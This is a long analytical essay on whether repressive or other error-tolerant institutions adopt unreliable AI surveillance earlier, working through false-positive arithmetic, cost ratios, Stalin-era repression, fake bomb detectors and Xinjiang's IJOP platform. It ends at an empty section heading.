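# Why error-tolerant users such as repressive states may adopt unreliable AI first

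## The argument and the arithmetic of errors

Police forces, border agencies and armies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search populations too large for officers to examine one person at a time. The software may compare faces on camera with a watchlist, or scan travel and phone records for patterns that resemble those of known offenders. It gives each person a score and flags anyone whose score is high enough. An officer may then ask for the person's papers, make an arrest or, in a war, order a strike. All such software makes mistakes, flagging people who have done nothing and missing some of those the institution is looking for.

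An institution's tolerance for errors depends on who bears the consequences. A bank that freezes the wrong account may lose a customer, and a court that convicts the wrong person may face an appeal and a scandal. A secret police force that detains the wrong person may lose nothing it cares about. Some institutions could therefore use AI systems that are still too unreliable for others. The most likely candidates are repressive states, meaning states that use their police, security services or armies to suppress political opposition or a population group, with little check from courts, press or voters.

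A looser form of this idea is common. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, describe a frequent assumption that AI favours autocracies because they can deploy it without oversight or public accountability. They dispute it, on the ground that AI brings both pressures and opportunities to every type of regime. The argument about errors is narrower, and easier to check, because it names a mechanism. It has four steps:

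1. Coercive institutions (bodies that can detain, punish, deport or kill) count a wrongful flag as cheap.
2. They therefore accept less reliable systems than other users would.
3. They therefore adopt AI earlier.
4. Governments should therefore change their export controls and their rules on deployment.

Each of these can fail even if everything before it holds. A police force that cares little about innocent people may still reject a bad system because false leads waste its officers' time. A ministry willing to run a crude system may still buy late because it lacks money, data or engineers. And even if repressive states do adopt first, an export control might not stop them, since they may be able to build the software at home or buy it elsewhere.

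The argument also isn't limited to one form of government. Democracies have police, immigration agencies and armies too, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that authoritarian practices, such as the expansion of surveillance infrastructure, are not confined to historically authoritarian regimes. The argument concerns error-tolerant users, meaning institutions that give wrongful flags so little weight that they gain from a system others would reject. Most of these users are probably in repressive states, but that has yet to be established.

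### Errors, and who decides what counts as one

A predictive system can flag an innocent or irrelevant person as a target (a false positive) or miss a real target (a false negative). It flags anyone who scores above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more real targets but also more innocent people. Whoever runs the system has to decide which error to have more of, and Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) stress in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better engineering doesn't remove this choice.

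The false-positive rate, the share of non-targets whom a system wrongly flags, is easy to confuse with precision, the share of flagged people who are real targets. The false-positive rate matters to someone walking past a camera, because it is an innocent person's chance of being flagged, while precision matters to an officer holding a list of names. When the base rate, the share of real targets in the population searched, is low, precision can be very low even if the false-positive rate is also low. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a 99% accurate system that scans a million people, ten of them real threats. It will catch most of the ten but also flag close to 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

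In one such search in Europe, airlines hand passenger records to national authorities, which screen them for possible terrorists and serious criminals. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar, Söderholm and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would produce 500,000 false positives a year in the European Union. Neither the directive behind the system nor the EU's Court of Justice, which reviewed it, deals with this problem. Both rely on a person to check each flag before anyone acts on it.

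All of these terms depend on someone having decided who is a real target, usually the institution that runs the system. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who break the compulsory hijab code. A camera that correctly identifies an uncovered woman has made no error by the government's standard, but anyone who rejects the law would count the flag as a wrong done to an innocent person. Anastasopoulos and Lian, who describe the cameras, also report that in 2022 local officials in China's Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' pandemic health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. The red codes gave false information about infection but succeeded in keeping depositors at home, and more accurate software would not have protected them.

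The gap is widest when a regime targets a whole category of people. Suppose that 500,000 people in a country of 10 million belong to a minority, and the regime regards all of them as dangerous. Software recognises 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 495,000 members of the minority and 95,000 other people, so by the regime's count 84% of its flags are correct. If 1,000 people in the country are planning violence, a court could find at most 1,000 real targets among the 590,000 people flagged, or 0.17%.

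A regime that sets out to detain an entire group has a fairly reliable system for that purpose, so by its own standards it isn't tolerating errors, even though a court would reject the purpose. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a security service that accepts bad predictions will also detain many innocent people. Only the service that accepts bad predictions fits the argument that error-tolerant users may adopt unreliable AI first.

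Democracies can leave the standard vague too. Wernick and colleagues note that the EU court never defined a true positive in passenger screening. It could mean a passenger whom a court later convicts, or only one whom an officer found worth questioning. Under the looser definition, almost any system looks good.

### When acting on a flag pays

Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost to an institution of acting on an innocent person, and $C_{FN}$ the cost of leaving a real target alone. Both are costs as the institution itself counts them. Suppose that a flagged person is a real target with probability $p$. If the institution acts, it expects a cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, since there is a chance of $1-p$ that the person is innocent. If it leaves the person alone, it expects a cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is cheaper when $p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}$, which rearranges to

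$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

For a list of flags that officers treat alike, $p$ is the precision of the list, and the right-hand side is the lowest precision at which acting is worthwhile (the required precision). Elkan (2001) derived the rule for machine learning in general in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states it in this form. Elkan's fuller version also covers the costs and benefits of correct decisions, so $C_{FP}$ becomes the extra cost of acting on an innocent person rather than leaving that person alone, and $C_{FN}$ becomes the extra cost of leaving a target alone rather than acting.

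Doubling both costs doesn't change the decision, so only the cost ratio $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$ matters, which is how bad the institution considers a false positive compared with a false negative. Acting is worthwhile when the number of correct flags per wrong flag exceeds this ratio. An institution with a cost ratio of 2 needs more than two correct flags for every wrong one, while one with a ratio of 1/100 needs just over one correct flag for every hundred wrong ones.

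A low precision requirement isn't necessarily sinister. In Elkan's example, it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one costs so much more than annoying a customer. How much a false positive matters depends on the action at least as much as on the institution. A border agency might sensibly open a suitcase on a 1% suspicion but require far more than that before deporting anyone.

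The public can also tolerate errors. Wernick and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,550 adults in Finland to estimate the false-positive rate that people would find justifiable for the sake of safe travel. The estimates were 14.7% for air travel, or about one innocent passenger in seven, and 9.7% for sea travel. The researchers suggest that Finns' high trust in their authorities may explain this, but they also doubt how well people account for privacy harms to others. Respondents didn't have to live with the error rates they endorsed, so the survey is weak evidence of what Finns would accept in practice. Still, it counts against simply equating error tolerance with repression.

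Elkan shows that if acting on an innocent person harms an institution no more than leaving that person alone, the institution's best policy is to label everybody a target. Such an institution has no use for software that tells people apart, so the argument applies where false positives do the institution some harm, but only a little.

Criminal courts, by contrast, are supposed to let some guilty people go free to avoid punishing innocent ones. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that letting ten guilty people go free is better than making one innocent person suffer, and lawyers call this Blackstone's ratio. Volokh (1997), in *n Guilty Men*, a half-joking history of the maxim, collects other figures: five from Matthew Hale, twenty from John Fortescue, a hundred from Benjamin Franklin and a thousand from Maimonides. Volokh also reports that Feliks Dzerzhinsky, the founder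 of the Soviet secret police, thought it better to execute ten innocent men than to leave one guilty man alive. In another of Volokh's stories, a British lawyer explains the usual maxim to a Chinese law professor, who asks for whom it is better.

*Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* treats the number, which nobody means literally, as a slogan for a general preference for false acquittals over false convictions. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) criticizes even that preference. It traces the preference's prominence largely to a time when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and finds that this history does not compellingly justify it today. A single legal system also doesn't apply the same ratio to every kind of case. Volokh notes that the US Supreme Court declined to extend the presumption against wrongful conviction to the commitment of mentally ill people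 to hospital.

If we read Blackstone's ratio to mean that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the required precision is 10/11, or 90.9%. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) gets the same 10/11 for a murder trial by assuming, for illustration, that a thirty-year sentence makes a false conviction ten times as bad. Dzerzhinsky's version gives 1/11, or 9.1%. Günther argues that a judge's required probability should never drop below one half, because some undeserved punishment is always worse than none. But that conclusion depends on leaving out deterrence and the locking up of dangerous people, which are probably what a security service cares about most.

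A court may also refuse a system for reasons unrelated to the harm its errors cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* discusses a puzzle in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard and nobody can tell which one held back. Any prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty. Most people still feel that a court shouldn't convict on that number alone, since it applies equally to everyone in the yard. If courts want evidence about the individual, a system that flags people because they resemble offenders might never satisfy them, however precise it became.

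### A worked example

Take a population of 10 million with 1,000 real targets, a base rate of one in 10,000. A system catches 99% of the targets, which makes 990 correct flags and 10 misses. The number of wrong flags depends on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 99,990 | 0.98% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,999 | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 990 | about 1,000 | 49.8% |
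| 0.001% | 990 | about 100 | 90.8% |
| 0.0001% | 990 | about 10 | 99.0% |

Suppose engineers improve the system over the years, so that it moves down the table. A security service that counts a miss as 200 times worse than a wrongful detention requires a precision of 1/201, or 0.5%, so it adopts the system at once and detains 101 innocent people for each real target. A user who weighs both errors equally needs 50% precision and waits until the false-positive rate is slightly below 0.01%. A court that follows Blackstone needs 90.9%, so it adopts last, when the rate is slightly below 0.001%.

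The ratios in this example are invented, and the security service's is extreme. It makes a miss twenty times worse, relative to a wrongful detention, than Dzerzhinsky's maxim does when taken literally. (At ten to one, a user would need 9.1% of flags to be correct and would narrowly reject even the system with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.) The example shows that the argument is coherent, because the same technology can become worth using at very different dates for different users. Showing that the argument is true would require evidence that real security services weigh errors in roughly this way and that reliability decides when they buy.

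The rule can be used to estimate the length of the head start. The highest false-positive rate that a user can accept is inversely proportional to the user's cost ratio. In the example it is 1.98% for the security service and 0.00099% for the court, a gap of 2,000 to one. Faster progress shortens the period in which only error-tolerant users want the technology. If engineers halve the false-positive rate every year, the court becomes willing to use the technology eleven years after the service does. If they cut the rate tenfold every year, the wait is a little over three years.

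The false-positive rate needn't fall steadily, though, and more data can raise it. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, models a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any given indicator, and the system flags anyone with 15 or more matches. In this model, innocent people have five matches on average, and about 226 in every million reach 15. Doubling the number of indicators to 2,000 without changing anything else raises that figure to about 83,000 in every million. The operator can lower it again by requiring more matches, at the risk of missing more targets.

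Narrowing the search has the opposite effect. Suppose that ordinary police work has already reduced the 10 million to 10,000 suspects who include all 1,000 targets. The crude system with a 1% false-positive rate now makes 990 correct flags and 90 wrong ones. Its precision is 91.7%, good enough for the Blackstone court. Anastasopoulos and Lian make a similar distinction. They say that AI can confirm who someone is when the state already has a suspect, but is much less reliable at finding dangerous people among millions of ordinary citizens. They also say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. That is too strong as a mathematical claim, since the last row of the table reaches 99%, but it may well be right as a forecast about finding dissidents, because people who know that software is monitoring them change the behaviour it looks for.

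The table favors the argument by holding the share of targets caught at 99% throughout. A court or a careful police force could adopt the same software at release and set a much higher threshold, accepting that it would catch fewer targets. If the highest scores belong to 100 real targets and five innocent people, acting on those alone gives a precision of 95%. The cautious user then misses nine targets in ten, but starts no later than the secret police. Whether this is possible depends on how well the software ranks people at the very top of its list, and for some tasks many of those people are innocent. Where it is possible, error tolerance affects how many people an institution flags but has little effect on when it adopts the software. This seems the most serious gap in the inference from accepting less reliable systems to adopting them earlier.

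Required precision also doesn't determine how many errors of each kind occur, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes about standards of proof. At the false-positive rate where the court in the example just becomes willing to adopt, the system flags 99 innocents and misses 10 targets. About ten innocent people suffer for every guilty one who escapes, the reverse of Blackstone's ratio. This happens even though the court has correctly applied its own weighting of the two errors, because it is searching a population in which innocents outnumber targets by almost 10,000 to one. Blackstone was thinking about defendants already before a judge.

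### The cost of handling a flag

So far a flag costs nothing unless it leads to a mistake. In reality somebody has to read it, find the person, and perhaps staff a cell. Let $h$ be this handling cost, which the institution pays on every flag it acts on, correct or not. Acting pays when $p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP} + h$, so the required precision becomes

$$p > \frac{C_{FP} + h}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

An institution that cares nothing about innocents ($C_{FP} = 0$) now needs a precision of at least $h/C_{FN}$. Flagging everybody is no longer worthwhile, so software that can tell targets from innocents is useful even to the most callous user. But the handling cost also makes crude systems less attractive. Suppose the security service in the example assigns the same cost to handling a flag as to a wrongful detention. Its required precision doubles to 2/201, or just under 1.0%. The system's precision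 of 0.98% is now slightly too low, and the service that would have adopted it at once has to wait for a better one.

Human review also adds to the handling cost, but it can raise precision. Suppose that reviewers look at all 100,980 flags from the crudest system, clear 99 of every 100 innocents and never clear a real target. About 1,000 innocents and 990 targets remain, and precision rises from 0.98% to 49.8%, the same gain as from cutting the software's false-positive rate a hundredfold. A careful institution with enough competent staff could therefore use bad software early. Without enough staff, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, alerts pile up and AI starts to lose the speed and scale that made it attractive.

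The Journal of Democracy's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) observes that a regime still relies on enforcers to handle the people its software finds, and that these enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. For a repressive state, $h$ therefore includes whatever it takes to keep its police obedient, which may increase if the system sends them after a hundred innocent people for each real target.

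## Why false positives cost repressive institutions little

The security service's cost ratio in the worked example was invented. A real institution's ratio could be low because wrongful flags do it little harm or because misses do it a lot. A police force that fears misses has a strong interest in software that finds people, while one that merely doesn't care about innocent people may not care whether the software finds anyone.

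### Victims without recourse

Where courts and elections work, a wrongly detained person can appeal, sue, talk to a newspaper and vote. Each of these makes the institution bear some of the victim's loss. Without these options, the state loses little more from a false positive than an officer's time, the use of a cell and the victim's labour.

People targeted by a repressive state may have no effective way to challenge its decisions. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) reports from Soviet archives that during Stalin's Great Terror of 1937 and 1938, relatives of arrested people sent the prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 letters of complaint a month, but the state set up no commission to assess them. China's pandemic health codes created a milder version of this problem. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe people whom the system coded red and quarantined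 without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. Sometimes a court exists but has no power over the state. In 2023 Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow subway's surveillance system had identified after a solo demonstration, won a privacy case at the European Court of Human Rights, but Russia had stopped recognising the court the year before.

Lack of recourse can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same Soviet regime had taken wrongful punishment more seriously in 1930, when it was forcing peasants onto collective farms and deporting, imprisoning or shooting the wealthier ones, whom it called kulaks. Gregory and colleagues found that the secret police examined tax records from peasants who said they weren't kulaks, and that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, warned officials against seizing the property of middling peasants. Those peasants had no more power to sue or vote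 than the victims of 1937, but the Politburo thought mistreating them would make collectivization harder. How much a false positive hurts a regime seems to depend partly on what the regime needs from the people it might wrong.

Perhaps people in some countries simply mind wrongful punishment less, so that even a government that listened to them would tolerate more of it. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) has asked people in many countries whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to let a guilty one go free. Xiong, Greenleaf and Goldschmidt (2017), in *Citizen attitudes toward errors in criminal justice*, compiled the answers, adding a separate Chinese survey from 2005. The other figures here are from 2006:

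| Place | Convicting the innocent is worse | Freeing the guilty is worse | Can't choose or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 84.2% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| United States | 67.9% | 28.2% | 4.0% |
| Russia | 54.8% | 15.6% | 29.6% |
| Britain | 52.2% | 29.1% | 18.7% |
| China | 44.4% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| South Africa | 39.3% | 45.4% | 15.4% |
| Taiwan | 37.7% | 47.3% | 15.0% |

These answers don't correspond to forms of government. Among Russians who picked a side, 78% thought convicting the innocent was worse, compared with 71% of Americans. In Taiwan and South Africa, both democracies, more people thought letting the guilty go free was worse. Opinion in China is almost evenly split, which gives some support to a cultural explanation, but people there are less inclined than Russians, and more inclined than Taiwanese, to put protecting the innocent first. The question also concerns criminal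 trials, and people may feel differently about detention in the name of national security.

Xiong and colleagues see a worldwide decline in concern for the innocent, from 70.8% in 1985 to 62.1% in 2006, but the earlier figure covers six countries and the later one 38. Bechert and Quandt (2010), in *ISSP data report*, find no general shift between 1996 and 2006 in the countries they could follow. They also find that Hungarians in 1990, just after socialism ended, were readier to convict the innocent than to free the guilty. Xiong and colleagues suspect a data-entry error and reverse the two Hungarian figures, so this result is not good evidence that repressive rule changes people's attitudes.

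Many people in democracies would accept a high number of false positives. *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go* (Uhl, 2023) cites a 2016 poll in which 40% of Americans preferred having 20,000 innocent people in prison to having 20,000 guilty people at large. If repressive states do have lower cost ratios, it is more likely because nobody can hold the state accountable for its mistakes than because their citizens don't mind them.

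### Officials judged on numbers

The officer who makes an arrest may weigh errors differently from the ruler. In July 1937 Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the Soviet secret police (the NKVD), issued an order that divided 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison sentences among the regions, to be completed in four months. Gregory and colleagues note that police chiefs lobbied for higher arrest limits, unlike Soviet factory managers, who lobbied for easier production targets. An officer who released someone later "proven" to be an enemy could be imprisoned himself. Ezhov replaced the head of the Ukrainian NKVD, who had arrested 160,000 people, with someone more fanatical. By the time Stalin stopped the operation in November 1938, it had produced about 387,000 death sentences and 381,000 prison sentences.

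Officers under this pressure also fabricated evidence. They tortured prisoners into naming accomplices, whom they could then arrest. Some officers chose victims who had large apartments. In the Perm region, the police arrested 4,142 people in an operation against Germans, but only 390 of those arrested were German.

A quota larger than the number of real targets makes false positives unavoidable, however good the software. If a region has 500 real targets and a quota of 5,000 arrests, at most 10% of the arrests can be correct. An officer who must meet that quota wants a supply of names and a reason for each arrest, and crude software can provide both. There are reports of arrest quotas in Xinjiang. But Anastasopoulos and Lian observe that local officials exaggerate threats when their leaders demand vigilance and suppress alerts when the leaders demand stability. So this incentive to accept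 false positives exists only where superiors reward large numbers, and it may disappear as soon as they change their minds.

### Frightening everyone else

A regime might lose nothing from false positives, and might even benefit from them, if punishing innocent people frightened others into obedience.

There is a problem with this reasoning. Suppose that people who join the opposition face a probability $q_1$ of punishment, people who stay out of it face a probability $q_0$, and the punishment costs its victim $F$. Fear of punishment discourages joining by

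$$(q_1 - q_0)\,F$$

If $q_1$ is 30% and $q_0$ is 1%, joining adds 29 percentage points of risk. If the police become careless and $q_0$ rises to 20%, joining adds only 10 points. If the two probabilities are equal, staying out of politics offers no protection, so the punishment deters nobody. According to Xiong and colleagues, many economists think that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence for this sort of reason, although some disagree.

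Arbitrary punishment could still work if people can see roughly what triggers it. Suppose software flags anyone who turns off their phone near a government building. Most of those people are harmless, but after a few arrests they will leave their phones on, and the few real conspirators will stand out. Random errors wouldn't have this effect. Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that regimes get much of their compliance because people believe they might be watched, and that visible mistakes undermine this belief.

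Of the possible causes of a low cost ratio, deterrence has the weakest support. Stalin doesn't seem to have been after it. Gregory and colleagues point out that he could have publicised the arrests in a press he controlled. Instead, the NKVD made arrests at night where it could and told the families of executed people that their relatives were in prison. This isn't conclusive because, as Gregory and colleagues concede, nobody can fully hide the arrest of almost a million people. *Killing Civilians in Civil War* describes mixed evidence on whether indiscriminate violence helps those who commit it, and many studies find that it harms them.

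### The cost of missing an opponent

A ruler who misses a single conspirator may lose power, and perhaps freedom or life. *Why did Putin invade Ukraine* presents a model in which repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what the dictator stands to lose later. Each wave of arrests would then make a false negative more dangerous for the ruler, who would be more willing to accept innocent victims in the next wave.

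In *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), Gregory and colleagues model why a rational dictator would knowingly kill innocent people. The version described here is from their 2007 working paper. A share $\alpha$ of the population are enemies, and the rest are "passive" citizens who would not revolt under the dictator's chosen policies. A revolt succeeds if more than a share $\theta$ of the population takes part. The secret police label each person as an enemy or a passive, and each label is correct with probability $\rho$, which is above one half. The dictator knows all three numbers but not who the real enemies are.

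The dictator first decides whether to hold elections or to repress, and sets policy. A dictator who represses then chooses how many of the people labelled enemies to "eliminate" by execution, imprisonment or exile. Each elimination costs the same whether the victim is an enemy or not, so the model has no special penalty for a false positive. The precision of the labels is

$$p = \frac{\rho\alpha}{\rho\alpha + (1-\rho)(1-\alpha)}$$

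To be safe, the dictator must reduce the enemies' share of the remaining population from $\alpha$ to $\theta$. That requires eliminating a share of the population equal to

$$m^* = \frac{\alpha-\theta}{p-\theta}$$

Suppose that 10% of the population are enemies and that a revolt needs more than 5%. The result depends heavily on how good the labels are:

| Labels correct | Precision | Population eliminated | Innocents eliminated, as a share of the population |
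|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91.7% | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 50.0% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 30.8% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| 70% | 20.6% | 32.1% | 25.5% |

A dictator who needs to eliminate a nearly fixed number of enemies will eliminate more people when his information is poor, because he eliminates more innocents for each enemy, whereas a court with poor evidence convicts fewer people. Such a dictator would use unreliable AI on a very large scale.

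With better information, a dictator who has already chosen repression kills fewer innocent people. But better information also makes repression more attractive, and in the model some dictators who would otherwise have held elections choose repression instead. More accurate surveillance could therefore save innocent people in one country but lead to new victims in another.

Gregory and colleagues test the model against Stalin's repressions by comparing the campaign against the kulaks with the mass operations of 1937 and 1938 and with operations against ethnic minorities. Officials could recognise a kulak by land and livestock. In 1930 the state set a limit of 60,000 camp sentences and executions, which officials slightly exceeded, and Moscow refused regional requests to raise it. By 1937 the NKVD had about 500,000 informants, but it was probably worse at identifying enemies because its list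 of them had become so vague, with categories such as "socially dangerous elements". As the model predicts, it killed and imprisoned far more people. It also executed or imprisoned 85% of those it arrested, up from about a third in 1930. In the model, a higher conviction rate can indicate worse information, because the police are labelling more innocents as enemies.

The model fits the evidence only loosely, however. There are only three campaigns, and Gregory and colleagues judge the number of enemies and the quality of information partly from the campaigns themselves. They contradict themselves on how secure Stalin felt in 1937, which affects what the model predicts. They also rate the information behind the ethnic operations as extremely good, which is hard to reconcile with the arrests in Perm. The model doesn't explain why the mass operations went so far beyond their original limits,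 though competition among police chiefs explains this quite well. *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns*, a short summary of the work by Sonin (2008), says that the facts are consistent with the model but don't prove it.

Stalin's own words are better evidence that he considered a false positive much less bad than a miss. He urged citizens to report suspicions even if they were right only 5% of the time. He may have said this only because reports are easy to check, but Gregory and colleagues also cite a remark in which he applied the same figure to killings within the party. By the decision rule, someone who accepts 5% precision counts a miss as at least 19 times worse than a wrongful killing. Ezhov told his officers that it was better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one spy to escape.

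### Preventive repression with better tools

Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, study the case in which technology helps both sides. They define preventive repression as what governments do to reduce the risk that opposition groups threaten their power, including by stopping them from organising. In their model the government chooses an amount of repression $r$, and the opposition simultaneously chooses an effort $e$. The government prevents the opposition from organising with probability $S(r)$. If it fails, the opposition brings it down with probability $G(e)$, so the government falls with probability

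$$[1-S(r)]\,G(e)$$

Better technology makes both repression and organising easier, but in the model repression always increases. Easier surveillance encourages the government directly, and if the opposition also becomes more active, the government has more to fear and represses more. Greater repression discourages the opposition, because its efforts become less likely to succeed. Even a technology that helps only the opposition leads to more repression, although the government would prefer to block it.

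This supports part of the argument about early adoption, because it explains why a threatened government would want surveillance tools that make repression cheaper. But the only cost of repression in the basic model is the resources the government spends on it. The model leaves out innocent people, so Dragu and Lupu assume, without explaining why, that false positives do the government little harm. They also define the technology as making repression cheaper, but unreliable AI might not, because the government would have to spend resources handling false leads.

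### The fake bomb detectors

In both models, the ruler knows how unreliable the tools are. On this account, Stalin knew how bad his information was and ordered killings with that in mind. The rival explanation is that institutions keep bad tools because someone has fooled or bribed them. The best test of that explanation predates modern AI.

The ADE 651 was a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna and no battery. Its British seller, James McCormick, claimed it could detect explosives, drugs and ivory from up to a kilometre away. Iraq spent about $85 million on more than 1,500 of them, and police used them at checkpoints throughout Baghdad. Thailand's security forces bought a similar British device, the GT200, and used it in the country's mainly Muslim far south, where insurgents were planting bombs. Neither device could detect anything. Small, usually unconscious movements of the user's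 hand made the antenna swing, as they do with a dowsing rod.

Thai scientists tested the GT200 in early 2010, after bombs had got past it and critics in the press and universities had pressed for a trial. Operators had to say which of four boxes contained explosives. They were right in 4 of 20 rounds, and guessing would have given about 5. The US Sandia National Laboratories had already found in a 2002 blind trial that the MOLE, a closely related device, did no better than chance. The ADE 651 failed a less formal test in 2009, when a guard and a driver working for The New York Times took two rifles undetected through nine Baghdad checkpoints that were using it.

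None of this ended their use quickly. Thailand's army chief defended the GT200 even after the trial. Britain banned exports of the ADE 651 to Iraq in 2010, and a British court sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison in 2013. Iraqi police were still using the device at checkpoints in July 2016, when Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi ordered them to stop after a truck bomb killed hundreds of people in Baghdad.

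Deliberate tolerance of error cannot explain these purchases. A detector that works at random flags bombers and everyone else at the same rate, so the people it flags are no more likely to be bombers than anyone else it scans. An institution willing to search someone on that evidence should be willing to search anyone, and has no reason to pay for the detector. The worst errors in Iraq were false negatives, which a security force is supposed to fear most. Bombs got through and killed police officers as well as civilians. Corruption is a better explanation. Iraqi authorities later arrested the general who had championed the device, on corruption charges.

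In Thailand, human rights groups reported that soldiers had detained villagers after a GT200 pointed at them or their homes. Emergency laws let soldiers hold suspects without charge, so a false alarm had almost no consequences for the soldiers, and the antenna gave them a reason for the arrest. Detention without charge also made it unlikely that a defence lawyer would demand a test of the device in court. Users can keep believing in a device when its false positives have few consequences for them, because nobody with the power to correct a mistake has to find out about it.

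Something similar could happen with AI. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that vendors of surveillance systems may overstate their reliability. *Why did Putin invade Ukraine* models a threatened dictator who values loyalty over competence, which makes bad decisions more likely. Buying unreliable software early is therefore weak evidence that an institution has weighed the errors and accepted them. It would be better evidence if the institution measured error rates, adjusted thresholds and chose the more accurate of two systems at the same price, because a bribed or deceived buyer has no particular reason to do any of this.

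## Xinjiang: from police software to mass detention

We need records of how an institution acted on a system's flags to tell whether it weighed the system's errors and accepted them, but police forces rarely release such records. Leaked files provide some for Xinjiang, in north-western China. The files date from 2017 to 2019, when the authorities were running a large network of internment camps, and concern the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), software that names people for officials to investigate.

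Xinjiang is home to most of China's nearly 11 million Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. According to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019), an article from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, riots in the regional capital killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them Han Chinese, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens more in several Chinese cities from 2013. The government began a "Strike Hard" campaign in 2014, which grew into mass detention after Chen Quanguo became the region's Party secretary in August 2016. By the late 2010s, the government had interned an estimated one to two million Uyghurs and members of other minorities. The transcript of a 2018 speech in ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister's Speech Describes Xi Jinping's Direction of Mass Detentions* (2022) supports this estimate.

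### From data to detention

Most of what outsiders know about how IJOP works comes from the advocacy group Human Rights Watch. It first described the platform in February 2018, in *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region*, using procurement notices and interviews. It then obtained a copy of the app officials used to communicate with IJOP, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* uses the results to describe the tasks the platform assigned to officials. It contains much less about the central system because the researchers never connected to its servers.

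IJOP started with data on everyone in Xinjiang. Cameras, some with facial recognition, sent it sightings, and wifi sniffers sent it the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. At some checkpoints, gates also recorded the phones of people who thought they were only showing an identity card. The platform also received records of petrol purchases, electricity use and parcel deliveries. Officials gathered the rest in person. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 of them on regular visits to households, and the IJOP app had fields for details such as a resident's blood type, car colour and height to the nearest centimetre.

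IJOP then used rules to flag anything that looked unusual, such as somebody other than the registered owner buying petrol for a car, a phone dropping off the network, or a household using more electricity than normal. It flagged people who stayed abroad "too long" and could flag people merely for being related to someone with a new phone number. The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

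Each flag became a task, labeled an "investigative mission" in the app. An officer received the person's name, identity number and supposed problem, went to ask about it, and filled in a form. For unusual electricity use, a menu listed explanations such as renovation, farming, new appliances, or tools with no reasonable domestic purpose. The officer then recorded whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further police investigation. Officials were supposed to act on IJOP's lists the same day, and the app scored them on how well they completed their tasks.

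This visit was the human review, which officials called "verification". They combined the flag with other information, such as a person's conduct at political study meetings, and decided what to do. According to two local work reports, those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". China's constitution requires a court or prosecutor to approve every arrest, but Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part. People could end up in a camp or prison, under house arrest or banned from travelling. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved freely for a week after leaving a detention centre, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him they updated the list every day and he had better stay at home.

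It is unclear how much of this was artificial intelligence. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents quoted by Inkyfada, described IJOP as a machine-learning platform that substitutes AI for human judgment. Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to consist of simple conditional statements ("if A, then B"), and could not tell whether the central system used anything more advanced. Yang (2019), in *The role of AI in China's crackdown on Uighurs*, accepted that AI helped put data into the system, for instance through facial recognition, but had seen no evidence by then that it was used in later stages. Some of the scoring was simple enough for a clerk to do by hand. Associated Press (2025) later found that administrators in Xinjiang often rated people on a 100-point scale and took off points for having a beard, being between 15 and 55, or just being Uyghur.

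So the AI probably recognised people, and much of the judgment about them came from rules that people had written. Either part can fail while the other works. In the summer of 2019 Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, put her identity card on a scanner at a mall and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside. Zhou, who tells the story in ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020), had gone outside her police precinct and knew that her card could give her away. The machine had identified her correctly. The weak part was the inference that someone like her, in that place, was a threat, and a better camera would not improve that inference.

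### One week in June 2017

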